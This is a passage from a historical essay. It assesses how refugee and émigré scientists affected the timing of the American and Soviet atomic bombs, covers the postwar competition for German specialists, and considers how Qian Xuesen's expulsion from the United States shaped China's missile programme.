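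Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941 and got permission to speed up research, but not to start production. Dennis writes that Bush waited for the third academy committee's report, but Gosling dates that report to 6 November. The British findings were therefore enough for the first approval, and the American review confirmed them afterwards. Roosevelt sent back his written approval in January 1942.

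### What the refugees did at each stage

Refugees contributed most to starting the bomb projects and least to running the factories. The best-known attempt to start one was Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt, which he drafted with Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee who had been the first to think of a nuclear chain reaction. Roosevelt responded by creating the Uranium Committee, whose first grant was $6,000. Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, doubts that the letter made much difference, because Roosevelt had already heard about fission from others, and by early 1941 the committee had failed to convince the government's science administrators that a bomb was worth building.

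The Americans also restricted the people who had brought them the idea. When Bush took over the uranium work in June 1940, he barred foreign-born scientists from the committee for security reasons. About a year later, after reading the MAUD draft, he put the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi in charge of the committee's theoretical studies.

Fermi was the most important immigrant in reactor physics. He left Italy in 1938, when Mussolini's racial laws threatened his Jewish wife. At Columbia University, he and Szilard worked on producing a chain reaction in natural uranium, which led to his reactor in Chicago. Eugene Wigner led the Chicago group that designed the reactors for making plutonium.

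At Los Alamos, Hans Bethe led the Theoretical Division. He had lost his post at Tübingen in 1933 and moved to Cornell in 1935. His deputy was Victor Weisskopf, from Vienna. John von Neumann, a Hungarian mathematician, was a consultant on implosion, the method used to set off the plutonium bomb. Peierls led a group that calculated how an implosion would unfold. One of its members, Klaus Fuchs, was spying for the Soviet Union. Frisch led the team that first measured the critical mass of uranium-235, which he had estimated very inaccurately in 1940. Edward Teller, another Hungarian, spent much of his time on the hydrogen bomb, which played no part in the war.

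Not all of these scientists came to the Allies because of Germany's dismissals. Fermi came from Italy. The Nuclear Museum's *Scientific Exodus* (2014) lists Wigner and von Neumann among the physicists whom the Nazis forced to flee, but it also notes that Princeton had hired both in 1930, so they might well have settled in America even if Hitler had not come to power.

The best count of refugees in senior posts covers only the Theoretical Division. Los Alamos National Laboratory states that Jews made up about two-thirds of the division's leadership in May 1945, but some of them, such as Richard Feynman and Robert Serber, were Americans rather than refugees. The laboratory profiles eight of the Jewish leaders, of whom four (Bethe, Weisskopf, Peierls and George Placzek) had left Europe because of the Nazis and one, von Neumann, had immigrated earlier. If these eight were all of the division's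 Jewish leaders, it had about twelve leaders in total, and a third of them were refugees.

Fakley lists nineteen scientists that Britain sent to Los Alamos. Six of them headed joint British and American groups, and three of those six, Frisch, Peierls and Placzek, were refugees. Lee also counts Egon Bretscher, who was Swiss, as a refugee, which would make four.

*Who Invented the Trinity Nuclear Test's Christy Gadget?* (2021) quotes J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, on how hard it would have been to replace Peierls, one of the refugees. Oppenheimer wrote that Peierls arrived when no competent senior theorist could have taken over the group without crippling other work, and called him "the most effective group leader in the Theoretical Division". Oppenheimer was praising a colleague, but the passage is more useful evidence than a general tribute because it identifies a specific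 shortage.

Industrial production, by contrast, relied mainly on Americans. Bush put Eger Murphree, a chemical engineer from Standard Oil, in charge of engineering studies and pilot plants. He appointed three American scientists, Lawrence, Harold Urey and Arthur Compton, to run the main research programmes. The chemical companies DuPont and Harshaw made the uranium compound needed for the separation experiments. By Lee's figures, peak employment was nearly 75,000 at the Oak Ridge production site and nearly 51,000 at Hanford, while the whole British contingent barely reached 100. Some British scientists worked on separating uranium, including about 35 with Lawrence at Berkeley, but those who joined the work on gaseous diffusion, another separation method, had all left it by the autumn of 1944.

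American industry had not been eager to hire refugees either. DuPont turned down the eminent biochemist Carl Neuberg because he "looked" too Jewish, according to a history quoted in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013). Refugees were concentrated in university physics partly because they could find jobs there.

### How much time they saved

People who worked on the Manhattan Project disagreed about how much the British had contributed, and some gave different assessments at different times. The project's official history called the British contribution "in no sense vital" and its technical and engineering part "practically nil". General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, thanked the British mission in August 1945 for its "great contributions", but in his 1963 memoir he called the British merely "helpful". Fakley, who was a scientific adviser at the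 British defence ministry, thinks there is no objective way to measure the contribution.

Lee concludes that the United States would have beaten Germany to the bomb with or without British help, but that the British scientists mattered far more than one would expect from their numbers. She questions whether a weapon would have been ready in August 1945 without them, but does not estimate any delay in months.

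Beating Germany to the bomb was an easy test, since Germany never started a serious bomb programme. Lee also assesses Britain's contribution, so her verdict is not a direct estimate of what the refugees contributed. She includes Chadwick and William Penney, who were not refugees, and excludes Fermi and Bethe, who came to America without joining the British project.

Wellerstein thinks it unlikely that the United States would have had a bomb by July or August 1945 if work had stayed as it was under the Uranium Committee in early 1941. In his view, the push came from the MAUD Committee. Since Frisch and Peierls's memorandum led to that committee, his argument implies that without them there would probably have been no bomb by August 1945, unless someone else had soon supplied the same push.

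The Frisch-Peierls memorandum makes a better counterfactual than the dismissals as a whole, because small causes do better on Fearon's test. If the British had put Frisch and Peierls to work on radar, the two might never have done the calculation, and little else about 1940 would have had to change.

Somebody else might have made Frisch and Peierls's calculation, since Peierls's formula was in print. But the American committee of May 1941 had not worked out the case for a fast-neutron bomb fourteen months after the memorandum, even though Cockcroft had briefed American scientists. In Britain, early results had been discouraging, and the government had moved resources from uranium to other defence work before the memorandum arrived. This suggests that the idea was not obvious, but also that the idea alone was not enough and that the Americans needed more than a year of British laboratory work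 before they took it seriously. Much of the credit for that work belongs to people who were not refugees.

The American project's dates give a rough estimate of the delay. Lawrence had been campaigning for faster uranium work since early 1941, before the MAUD Committee reported. On 9 March 1942, Bush told Roosevelt that Lawrence had enriched samples of uranium-235 and that new calculations pointed to a smaller critical mass than expected. If, without the British findings, Bush had first gone to the president because of this news, he would have gone five months later than he did. If everything afterwards had taken the same amount of time, the first bomb would have been ready in early January 1946 instead of on 6 August 1945.

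To have a bomb by the end of August, the project would have had to make up about 126 of the 151 lost days. It could have made up some of them, because the Americans were still exploring several routes to a bomb in the first half of 1942, and a later start might have spared them some unproductive work. But Gosling describes the project from that spring as having plenty of money and too little time, so it had little room to go faster.

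The five-month estimate could be too high or too low. Japan would still have attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, which might have freed funds for a bomb or might equally have strengthened Conant's case for shelving uranium. Lawrence received $400,000 that December from a programme that the MAUD report had helped to accelerate, so without the report his results might have come later. The Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* points out that no single decision created the American project, so any one meeting is an imperfect marker. Still, a delay of only four weeks would have been enough to miss August. Without the memorandum, the bomb would probably have come after that month, but how long after is a guess.

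The effect of removing the refugees from the laboratories is harder to estimate and would have differed between the two types of bomb. The uranium bomb was delayed by the supply of material from Oak Ridge, so slower theoretical work might not have delayed it further. The main exception is Frisch's experiments, which Lee credits with making a test of the uranium bomb unnecessary. The plutonium bomb depended on implosion, which Peierls and von Neumann worked on, and Los Alamos did not test the bomb until 16 July. If the project had started on time but without its refugee theorists, the United States might have had one bomb to use in early August instead of two.

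On this reckoning, the refugees affected the date of the bomb most through a few pages that two of them wrote before there was a project to join. Britain and America also took in hundreds of other refugee scholars. The American Emergency Committee in Aid of Displaced German Scholars helped more than 300 between 1933 and 1941, about 100 of them physicists. In 1933 nobody yet knew how to build an atomic bomb, so nobody could have picked out the scholars who would matter to it.

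### Émigré chemists and American patents

Historians can name the physicists who helped build the bomb, but they can't easily measure what those physicists added. Moser and colleagues measured the effect of émigrés in chemistry, where inventors routinely patent their work. They started with all 535 chemistry professors and lecturers at German and Austrian universities. The Nazi government dismissed 93 of them, and 26 of those went on to work in the United States.

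To see whether the émigrés made Americans more inventive, Moser and colleagues compared two groups of patent classes, the categories into which the US Patent Office sorts inventions. In 60 classes, at least one émigré had taken out an American patent between 1920 and 1970. In another 106, other German chemists had patents but the émigrés had none. German academic chemists were therefore active in both groups. The comparison counted only patents by American inventors and excluded the émigrés' own.

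| American patents per class per year | 1920–32 | 1933–70 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 classes with émigré patents | 149 | 287 | +138 |
| 106 classes with patents by other German chemists only | 218 | 249 | +30 |

The raw difference between the two changes is about 108 patents per class per year. To refine it, Moser and colleagues estimated an equation much like the one Waldinger used for German departments:

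*patents*(*c*, *t*) = *β* × *émigré*(*c*) × *after*(*t*) + *controls*(*c*, *t*) + *class*(*c*) + *year*(*t*) + *error*

Here *émigré*(*c*) is 1 for a class with émigré patents and 0 otherwise, and *after*(*t*) is 1 once the dismissals have begun. The controls include the age of the field and the number of patents by foreigners from countries that took in none of the dismissed chemists. With these controls, *β* is 75 patents, or 31 percent of the average in the comparison classes.

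Moser and colleagues made a second estimate because the émigrés might have moved into fields that were about to grow. It used the fields in which the dismissed chemists held patents before 1933, since they could hardly have chosen those with American prospects in mind. This gave a rise of 71 percent. One explanation for the higher figure is that anti-Semitism had kept émigrés out of the most promising American fields, so the simpler comparison would have understated their effect. The second estimate is also much less precise.

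The increase came from newcomers. Among the some 210,000 American inventors who had patents in these classes before 1933, those in émigré fields did not become more productive afterwards than the others. But 58 more inventors per year entered each émigré class than expected from the comparison, an increase of 35 percent. About three-quarters of them had never patented in any of the 166 classes. Part of the increase came from the 47 people who shared a patent with an émigré. They had 8 patents between them before 1933 and 568 afterwards, most of them in émigré fields.

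These estimates call for caution because only 13 of the 26 émigrés took out American patents, so a few people determine which fields count as émigré fields. Those fields also had fewer patents than the others before 1933 and may have been catching up. When Moser and colleagues allowed each patent class to follow its own earlier trend, the estimates stayed about the same size but became much less certain, and many of the yearly estimates were no longer statistically significant.

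The results are also weak evidence about the bomb. Moser and colleagues left out the physicists because those on the Manhattan Project produced knowledge that was often secret and rarely patented. The effect on American patents was also largest in the 1950s and early 1960s, too late for a weapon needed in a war that ended in 1945. A state that takes in a rival's chemists can expect them to draw new people into their fields over decades, which is useful in a long contest.

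## The contest for German specialists after 1945

The armies that occupied Germany in 1945 competed for the same few thousand engineers and scientists. Each government wanted to use them and to keep them from the others. *Serving Two Dictators* (Mick, 2010) reports that the Soviet Union took about 3,000 specialists between 1945 and 1947, only a minority of whom had university degrees. The American programme, Operation Paperclip, brought over at least 1,600 scientists and their dependents in all, according to a government briefing published by the National Security Archive.

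### Use and denial in American policy

The Joint Chiefs of Staff began the American effort as Project Overcast on 20 July 1945. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Paperclip* recounts that it became Paperclip in March 1946, after protests against employing recent enemies on military work. The most famous recruits were Wernher von Braun and other leading V-2 rocket engineers.

Denial soon became an official aim. In a 1946 telegram in their *SWNCC 257 File*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told General Joseph McNarney, the American commander in Europe, that Washington was considering expanding Paperclip "to provide also for denial". The expanded programme would allow up to 1,000 German scientists in the United States at a time, let them stay longer and admit their families. Meanwhile, McNarney was to watch the scientists on the chiefs' denial lists as closely as he could.

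By 1949, the priority was to keep German specialists from potential enemies. The Joint Intelligence Objectives Agency, which ran Paperclip, summed up the chiefs' policy as "denial to potential enemies is paramount", in a passage reproduced in the US Air Force's *German Scientists* (1950). In *Roster of Specialists Brought to the United States under the Paperclip Program*, the agency's director, Ellis (1951), described its work as the "employment and denial" of eminent German and Austrian scientists.

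Some measures served only to deny specialists to rivals. Mick writes that Britain took Germany's top nuclear physicists to Farm Hall to put them out of Soviet reach. In their zone of Germany, American officials used extra rations and reopened laboratories to try to keep listed scientists content. In 1949 Washington refused to finance a group of German and Austrian inventors in Switzerland that included the aircraft designer Willy Messerschmitt. American military officials thought such a group should not be allowed to form at all.

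The Americans also required exit permits, but this control was weak because the zones had open borders. The Air Force complained that a scientist refused a permit could walk into the French or Soviet zone. The Joint Intelligence Objectives Agency worried that refusing short trips would make specialists more receptive to Soviet offers, so it often approved the trips. In November 1949 the CIA reported that Karl Wirtz, a nuclear physicist in the most critical category, was corresponding with recruiters for an Argentine atomic programme. The next month the Joint Chiefs cleared him for a trip to Spain, from which he planned to go on to Buenos Aires.

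In the CIA's *German Scientists* (1950), an official called the early denial programme "almost a complete failure". He blamed immigration rules and the lack of firm job offers. Josef Schintlmeister, a physicist the Soviets had already recruited, once came into the American zone to look for more recruits. The Americans had no firm job to offer him. They considered kidnapping him or making the Soviets distrust him, but he went back to Russia. In July 1946, McNarney had recommended that the United States give up denial inside its zones and move the most important people to America.

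The agency tried this on a larger scale in 1951 with Project 63, which sent recruiters to Germany to bring scientists to the United States. By then West Germany had its own government, and keeping scientists from the Soviet Union meant taking them from an ally. B. R. Shute, the head of intelligence at the American High Commission, complained that Washington did not understand the programme's effect on Germany "in 1951, not in 1946". His letter, in the CIA's *Reply to Memoranda* (1951), says he and his colleagues had the recruiters sent home just in time to prevent official German and British protests.

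### How the Soviet Union took its specialists

The Soviet Union collected nuclear scientists first. About 40 Soviet atomic scientists went to Germany in spring 1945 to look for people, equipment and uranium, according to *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000). The only Soviet atomic laboratory had fewer than 100 staff, so the search must have nearly stopped its work for two months.

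Some Germans agreed to go to the Soviet Union but did not always agree to what happened next. The physicist Manfred von Ardenne flew to Moscow on 21 May, expecting to sign an agreement for a new institute. Ten minutes after he left for the airport, soldiers arrived and packed his laboratory into about 750 boxes. Oleynikov counts him among the volunteers. Mick is more sceptical, because von Ardenne had also offered his services to the Americans, who reached Berlin after the Red Army.

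Most of the others had no choice. On the night of 21–22 October 1946, Soviet troops put about 2,300 experts and their families on trains to the Soviet Union. They had identified the houses in advance and surrounded each one before ordering the occupants to pack.

The CIA's *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program* (1957) describes how the nuclear specialists worked under guard, at first on five-year contracts. A group in Obninsk had two-year contracts. When these ran out in 1948 and the authorities fenced in the site, two of the scientists went on strike. One of them, Karl-Heinrich Riewe, received 25 years in labour camps. Some Germans also won Stalin Prizes, which came with large cash bonuses. Most of the nuclear scientists went home in 1955, after more than two years of "cooling off" away from secret work.

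### Rockets

The United States had the better pick of the rocket engineers. When Soviet specialists entered the underground V-2 factory near Nordhausen after the Americans had left, they found many parts but few experts, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Soviet rocket research in Germany after World War II*. The German team they built under Helmut Gröttrup included people who had never worked at Peenemünde, the wartime rocket centre.

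After the October deportation, this team worked for NII-88, the main Soviet rocket institute, near Moscow. The Germans helped reconstruct the V-2's drawings and assemble ten rockets from German parts, the first of which flew on 18 October 1947. At least one early rocket went as far as 180 kilometres off course, and the Soviets still depended on German guidance specialists, according to War on the Rocks.

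Yet the Soviet government had planned from the start to isolate the Germans. In August 1946, two months before the deportation, it created a branch of NII-88 on Gorodomlya, an island in a lake some 200 miles northwest of Moscow. By mid-1948, most of the team was living there behind barbed wire. According to Zak's *History of the Gorodomlya Island*, the branch had a wind tunnel and an engine test stand but very little contact with the rest of the Soviet rocket industry.

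Gröttrup's group designed the G-1, a successor to the V-2 with a warhead that separated from the rocket. Soviet reviewers praised the design in December 1948 but did not approve it for production. By then Sergei Korolev, the leading Soviet designer, had permission to build his own successor, the R-2, which also had a detachable warhead. In April 1949 the armaments minister, Dmitry Ustinov, asked the Germans for a rocket that could carry three tonnes for 3,000 kilometres. Nobody told them that Korolev's team was working to the same specification. Soviet visitors collected the Germans' drawings and calculations but never invited them to help build the rocket.

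In October 1951 the group still had 166 specialists. Ustinov (1951), in *Memorandum of D. F. Ustinov to L. P. Beria*, wrote that they had helped considerably at first and that some of their later work had gone into Soviet designs, but that they were no longer of much use because they had been cut off from modern science for so long. His own ministry was largely responsible for this isolation. He was writing a month after the government had decided to send them home, so he had some reason to play down their value. But the dates support his assessment, since Korolev's R-2 had approval about two years after the Germans arrived.

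The Americans got the leaders of the German V-2 engineers, and the Soviets got enough of the others, along with parts and drawings, to learn how to build the rocket. To prevent this, the Americans would have had to remove the hardware and nearly everyone who could help the Soviets learn.

Keeping the Germans apart also limited what they could reveal later. Siddiqi (2008) reports in *Soviet rocket man was known in West* that most Western information on Soviet rocketry in the 1950s came from interviews with returned Germans. Yet the declassified CIA records rarely mention Korolev, and never as a chief designer. This secrecy also meant that the Soviets got less out of Gröttrup's team than they might have.

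### Riehl's uranium

Nikolaus Riehl probably contributed more to the first Soviet bomb than any other German. He was the chief scientist of the Auer company, Germany's main producer of uranium metal, and had moved to a village west of Berlin hoping that British or American troops would get there first. In mid-May 1945 two Soviet physicists dressed as colonels found him and asked him to come to Berlin for a "few days", but the Soviets held him for ten years.

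The Soviets put Nikolaus Riehl to work at a former munitions plant in Elektrostal, near Moscow, which they equipped with machinery from the German company Auer. His group had only 14 German specialists. They had to turn uranium compounds into metal pure enough for a reactor, since impurities such as boron absorb the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Soviet industry had never produced uranium on this scale.

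The group began with its wartime German methods but soon improved on them. It learned of a better way to purify uranium, using ether, from the official US history of the Manhattan Project, published in August 1945. Two of Riehl's colleagues had the process ready by June 1946. A Soviet scientist suggested another improvement, making the metal from uranium tetrafluoride rather than oxide. Riehl suspected that the idea came from espionage, but some Russian accounts credit Soviet work from 1944.

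The CIA estimated that Riehl's group had probably sped up Soviet production of uranium metal by 6 to 12 months. Riehl received a Stalin Prize and the title Hero of Socialist Labour after the first Soviet nuclear test. By 1950 the uranium plant had nearly 10,000 workers and no longer needed him.

The larger German groups, led by von Ardenne and the Nobel laureate Gustav Hertz, worked by the Black Sea and mostly studied how to enrich uranium. They developed better membranes for the enrichment plants, and some members, including Gernot Zippe, developed a centrifuge that later became very important in other countries. But the first Soviet bomb used plutonium, so this work could not have sped up its development.

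The CIA found no sign that the Germans had contributed directly to weapon design or plutonium production. It thought they had helped indirectly by freeing Soviet scientists for the most sensitive work. Their help probably saved less labour than this suggests, because the Soviets often assigned a parallel group of their own people to the same problem, which received the Germans' data but rarely shared its own.

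### The attempt to buy up the world's uranium

Besides trying to control people, the Americans worked with the British to control uranium. In June 1944 the two governments set up the Combined Development Trust to buy ore, above all from the Belgian Congo. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) reports that they controlled about 90 percent of the world's high-grade ore by the end of the war. General Groves thought the Soviet Union might need up to 20 years to build a bomb, partly because he believed it had little usable ore. Many of the scientists expected it to take about five.

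The Soviets were very short of uranium. In May 1945 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of their nuclear project, had seven tonnes of uranium oxide. His first experimental reactor would need 46 tonnes of uranium, and the first plutonium reactor another 150.

Soviet search teams in Germany made up the shortfall in uranium. They found almost 100 tonnes of uranium oxide at Auer's plant in Oranienburg, which American aircraft had bombed in March 1945 because Groves wanted to keep it from the Soviets. Two physicists, Yuli Khariton and Isaak Kikoin, learned that another large stock was in a town called Neustadt. The Soviet zone had ten towns of that name, and the two men visited nine before finding more than 100 tonnes in barrels at a tannery in the tenth.

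Kurchatov reported in 1946 that the teams had brought back 300 tonnes of uranium oxide and other compounds. If it had all been oxide, it would have contained about 250 tonnes of uranium, more than the roughly 200 tonnes needed to start both reactors. Germany had obtained some of its uranium from the Belgian Congo, whose supply the Allies were trying to control.

A 90 percent share of the high-grade ore mattered only if the Soviets could not find 200 tonnes of uranium elsewhere. The German stock gave them time to develop their own supply, and from 1947 they processed lower-grade Soviet ore as well. Ord points out that uranium is so common in low-grade ore that no one could have controlled it for long.

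When the Soviets tried to buy a few hundred kilograms of uranium compounds from the United States in 1943, Groves had the order approved because he feared that a refusal would reveal uranium's importance to the American programme. He also hoped to trace the shipment to their laboratory.

### Klaus Fuchs

Espionage gave the Soviet Union much of what denial was meant to keep from it. Klaus Fuchs, the spy in Peierls's group at Los Alamos, was a German communist who fled to Britain in 1933 and finished training as a physicist there. The British interned him as an enemy alien in 1940, then released and cleared him for work on the bomb in 1941. That year he began passing secrets to the Soviets. In June 1945 he gave them a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. He confessed in January 1950.

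Soviet designers made good use of such material. The first Soviet reactor and bomb were almost exact copies of American ones, according to The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb*. The historian David Holloway and others estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. That estimate includes more than Fuchs's spying, since Kurchatov had seen over 200 intelligence reports on the American programme by the end of 1942, before Fuchs reached Los Alamos.

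Fuchs was a capable theorist who helped Britain with the bomb, but he also passed its design to the Soviet Union. A ban on refugees would have been a poor remedy because it would have excluded Peierls, Frisch and Bethe along with Fuchs, and missed Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, American-born spies at Los Alamos who also passed on information about implosion. Closer scrutiny of Fuchs's politics would have done the Allies much less harm.

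The Soviet Union faced a similar risk with its German specialists. Other documents at the National Security Archive show that British and American intelligence ran a programme called Dragon to identify the Germans in the Soviet nuclear project and find out when they would return. The Soviet Union intended the cooling-off years to make the Germans' knowledge out of date.

### What set the date of the first Soviet bomb

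The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Help from abroad would not have been much use without Soviet physicists. They had worked out independently that a bomb needs fast neutrons. When they captured Heisenberg's reactor calculations in 1945, they learned little from them because they could already solve harder problems.

Nobody can sensibly put a number of months on that contribution, since without it there would have been no programme to speed up. For the other inputs there are estimates:

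| Input | Time saved | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| German uranium | about 1 year | Kurchatov, as Khariton recalled |
| Riehl's group | 6 to 12 months in making uranium metal | CIA |
| Espionage | 1 to 2 years | Holloway and other historians |
| All German people, materials and equipment | up to 5 years | Oleynikov |

Oleynikov suggests that without German help the Soviets would probably have had a bomb within ten years, as American intelligence expected. That figure looks too high, and the American forecast is weak evidence for what would have happened. He makes a stronger case that German equipment mattered. Soviet laboratories depended on German electronics for years, and the control board at the test site contained some 200 relays from a V-2 factory. But he notes that the Soviets could have bought equipment elsewhere, as they had in the 1930s.

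The estimates cannot be added together because some of the savings overlap. Without the German uranium, Riehl's group would have had little to process in 1946, so its skill would have saved less time.

Stalin gave the project full priority on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima had shown that a bomb would work. The experimental reactor started on 25 December 1946, the plutonium reactor on 10 June 1948, and the test followed almost 15 months later. These dates suggest that the slowest part of the project was probably getting uranium and turning it into plutonium in the reactors. If so, the uranium and Riehl's metal brought the test forward directly. Fuchs's description of the bomb did so only if designing a bomb without it would have taken longer than making the plutonium. It might well have, since Soviet physicists first tested a bomb of their own design in September 1951, though they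 had given priority to the copy.

Capturing Riehl's small group might therefore have delayed the Soviet bomb more than recruiting hundreds of other Germans did. By the CIA's estimate, the first Soviet test would have come between February and August 1950 if the rest of the programme could not make up the lost time. Even the five-year delay estimated by Oleynikov would have moved the test only to 1954, long before the 1965 date implied by Groves's forecast.

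A short delay could still have mattered. Oleynikov argues that without German help the Soviet Union would have been less aggressive and the Korean War might have gone differently. Even a delay of one year, rather than his five, would have pushed the first Soviet test past the start of the war in June 1950. It is much harder to say whether Stalin would then have refused to back the North Korean invasion.

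## Qian Xuesen's expulsion and China's missiles

Qian Xuesen (spelled Tsien Hsue-shen in American documents of the time) was a Chinese engineer who worked on rockets for the US military and later ran China's missile institute. In between, the US government ordered him deported but also kept him from leaving the United States for five years.

Qian came to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on a scholarship in 1935. He then took a doctorate at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), where he joined the rocket group that grew into the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. His teacher Theodore von Kármán calls the young Qian "an undisputed genius" in *Dr. Tsien of Red China*, a chapter of his memoirs. Von Kármán nominated him for the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Group in 1945. Qian went to Germany with the group that year and questioned captured rocket engineers, including Wernher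 von Braun.

### Two orders against one man

In June 1950 the government withdrew Qian's security clearance because it suspected that he had been a Communist. Some evidence supported this. The first wife of his colleague Frank Malina recalled seeing him at meetings of a Communist Party group made up mostly of Caltech scientists. Nothing indicates that he had party ties outside Pasadena.

Qian decided to return to China, but in August 1950 the authorities seized his baggage, saying it contained classified material. They arrested him on 7 September and released him two weeks later on $15,000 bail. These details come from the Chinese diplomat Wang Bingnan, as summarised by his American counterpart, U. Alexis Johnson, in *Telegram 354 from Geneva*. Wang also said that a Caltech dean had found only Qian's own research and published books in the baggage. Johnson replied that whether Qian had tried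 to take secrets was a question of fact, and declined to debate it.

The Immigration Service then ordered Qian deported under an immigration law that called for the removal of foreign Communists. It also forbade him to leave, under another rule that let officials hold foreigners whose knowledge might endanger national security. By March 1953 The New York Times had reported that both orders were in force. Qian went on working at Caltech but could not travel outside Los Angeles County.

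Qian was one of many Chinese scientists and students the United States held in this way, with estimates ranging from 120 to about 175. Everett Drumright, a senior State Department official for East Asia, described the procedure in *Memorandum by the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Far Eastern Affairs*, written in May 1954. The Justice Department had begun it in late 1950 as a temporary measure, and from 1952 a Defense Department board was to decide whose training made them too dangerous to release. Drumright doubted that it had achieved much, since he thought "very few if any" of the detainees were good enough for their work in China to harm American security.

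The orders had also become a diplomatic burden. China was holding about 40 Americans, and Drumright complained that the orders made it look as though the United States was doing the same. The Justice and Defense Departments would review the cases only if the State Department promised to trade the Chinese for Americans. Drumright considered such a trade morally and legally dubious.

That month, an interdepartmental committee recommended that the government hold only people whose return would "substantially injure" American defence, according to the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the United States Delegation*. In June, another State Department telegram reported that an informal Defense Department review had found only one such person, Qian. It added that he no longer wanted to leave. He may have changed his mind or told officials what they wanted to hear, but in June 1955 he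 wrote to a senior Chinese official asking for help getting home.

### The release

The Immigration Service lifted the other restraining orders by 24 March 1955 but kept Qian's until 3 August, according to the State Department's *Telegram 678 to Geneva*. The American ambassador, Johnson, and the Chinese ambassador, Wang, began talks in Geneva on 1 August, and Wang announced that day that China had freed eleven American airmen. On 8 August Wang raised Qian's case and cited the letter, and Johnson answered that Qian could go if he wished. The Immigration Service had revoked the order five days before Wang cited the letter, though the letter is often said to have won Qian's freedom.

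*Negotiating the Return of Civilians* (Xia, 2021) shows from Chinese records that Beijing released the airmen to put pressure on Washington and prepare for higher-level talks, so the United States did not simply swap Qian for them. Chinese diplomats had tried to avoid trading convicted Americans for Chinese students. Still, both governments treated detained citizens as bargaining chips, and Qian benefited. They agreed on the return of civilians on 10 September, and he was due to sail from Los Angeles a week later.

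Officials said they released Qian because his knowledge was out of date. *America's Greatest Strategic Blunder*, an online essay, reports that President Eisenhower approved the release because Qian's classified knowledge from 1950 was "by now outdated by later research". The essay dates this approval to 4 August, a day after the Immigration Service revoked the order, so it may not be reliable on the details. The reasoning is plausible, and the Soviet Union reasoned similarly when it kept its German specialists away from secret work before sending them home.

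China had no missile industry in 1955, and it needed Qian's understanding of how to set one up. Five years probably made his knowledge of particular American rockets less useful, but that broader understanding goes out of date much more slowly.

### What he did in China

Qian reached China in October 1955. The following February he gave the government a written proposal for an aviation and missile industry. In October 1956 the Ministry of National Defence opened a missile research institute, the Fifth Academy, with Qian as its first director. He lectured to its recruits, most of them young graduates who knew little about rockets. He also directed the new Institute of Mechanics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

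China's leadership trusted Qian enough to send him to Moscow in September 1957 to negotiate for Soviet missiles. The Wilson Center's *Report on Meetings Between Chinese and Soviet Representatives on Rocket Production* (1957) lists him first among the ten Chinese representatives. The talks concerned the S-75 anti-aircraft missile and the R-2, which Sergei Korolev's team had designed as a successor to the German V-2.

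The transcript of a later session, published as the Wilson Center's *Meeting of the Ministry of Defense Industry* (1957), shows Qian planning an industry rather than designing a missile, though his questions required an understanding of rockets. He asked what the missiles cost, which fuels and raw materials they required, and what radio equipment they used, so that China could decide which factories should make it. He also asked how to divide 50 Chinese students in the Soviet Union among the different missiles. He told the Soviets that China lacked the industry, materials and technical staff to set up four institutes at once, and settled for two, one for rockets and one for guidance.

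Qian's record as a designer in China is less impressive. In 1960 he began work on an intercontinental missile with a range of 10,000 kilometres. The project was far too ambitious, and the government eventually cancelled it. It was reportedly the last missile project he managed. He also clashed with engineers trained in Soviet methods, because he preferred the American approach.

Like the Frisch-Peierls memorandum, Qian's 1956 proposal put a scientist's case to a government before a programme existed. Frisch and Peierls had to show that a bomb was possible. By 1956 everyone knew that missiles worked, so Qian instead had to persuade China's leaders that a poor country could build them. His reputation in America must have helped, and the American government had added to it by refusing for five years to let him leave.

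### The other inputs

The Soviet Union supplied China with a working missile to copy. In the Moscow talks, the Soviets priced an R-2 at 533,000 roubles without ground equipment, and the complete technical documentation at 3 million, less than the price of six missiles. Plans for the two institutes, including their special equipment, would cost another 17.5 million. The Soviets also sent advisers to teach the Chinese how to use what they had bought.

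*Between Aid and Restriction*, a history of Soviet nuclear aid to China, traces the decline of that aid to the summer of 1958, when China surprised Moscow by shelling an island held by Taiwan. China then failed to hand over an American air-to-air missile it had captured. The Soviets in turn never delivered the teaching model of an atomic bomb they had promised, and their last nuclear advisers had gone home by August 1960. By then they had helped China establish a comprehensive nuclear industry.

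The missile advisers left too. Our China Story, a history website, recounts that they took their teaching plans and technical data with them when China's copy of the R-2 was almost finished. China had planned to fly the copy in October 1959, but it flew about thirteen months late, on 5 November 1960. The withdrawal cannot explain most of that delay, because the project was already ten months behind when the last advisers left.

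| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1960 | China launches a Soviet-built R-2 |
| 5 November 1960 | First flight of the Chinese copy, the Dongfeng-1 |
| 21 March 1962 | First launch of the Dongfeng-2, a longer-range missile, fails |
| 29 June 1964 | First successful Dongfeng-2 flight |
| 16 October 1964 | First Chinese atomic bomb test |
| 27 October 1966 | A Dongfeng-2 carries a live nuclear warhead to its target |

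The US State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 13–2–62*, concluded in 1962 that China's nuclear and missile programmes had depended heavily on Soviet assistance from the start, but that by mid-1960 they were probably far enough along to survive without it. The analysts admitted they knew little about the kind and amount of Soviet aid, but later events proved them right that the programmes could continue after it ended.

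China's leaders also gave these weapons priority over much else that a poor country needed. They kept funding the weapons through the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao's failed attempt at rapid industrialisation. As an engineer, Qian could encourage that decision, but he didn't have the authority to make it.

### If he had stayed in California

Qian had been a permanent U.S. resident since 1947, and he would probably have stayed at Caltech if officials had let him keep his security clearance in 1950. Little else about the period would have to change, so this counterfactual does well on Fearon's test. It is harder to say what China would have done without him.

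It is very hard to believe the claim, often repeated in China, that Qian's return brought the country's missiles and atomic bomb forward by 20 years. Other scientists led the work on the bomb, so his absence would hardly have delayed it. For missiles, the claim would mean that without him China would have needed until 1980 to copy a rocket whose drawings Moscow was ready to sell it in 1957.

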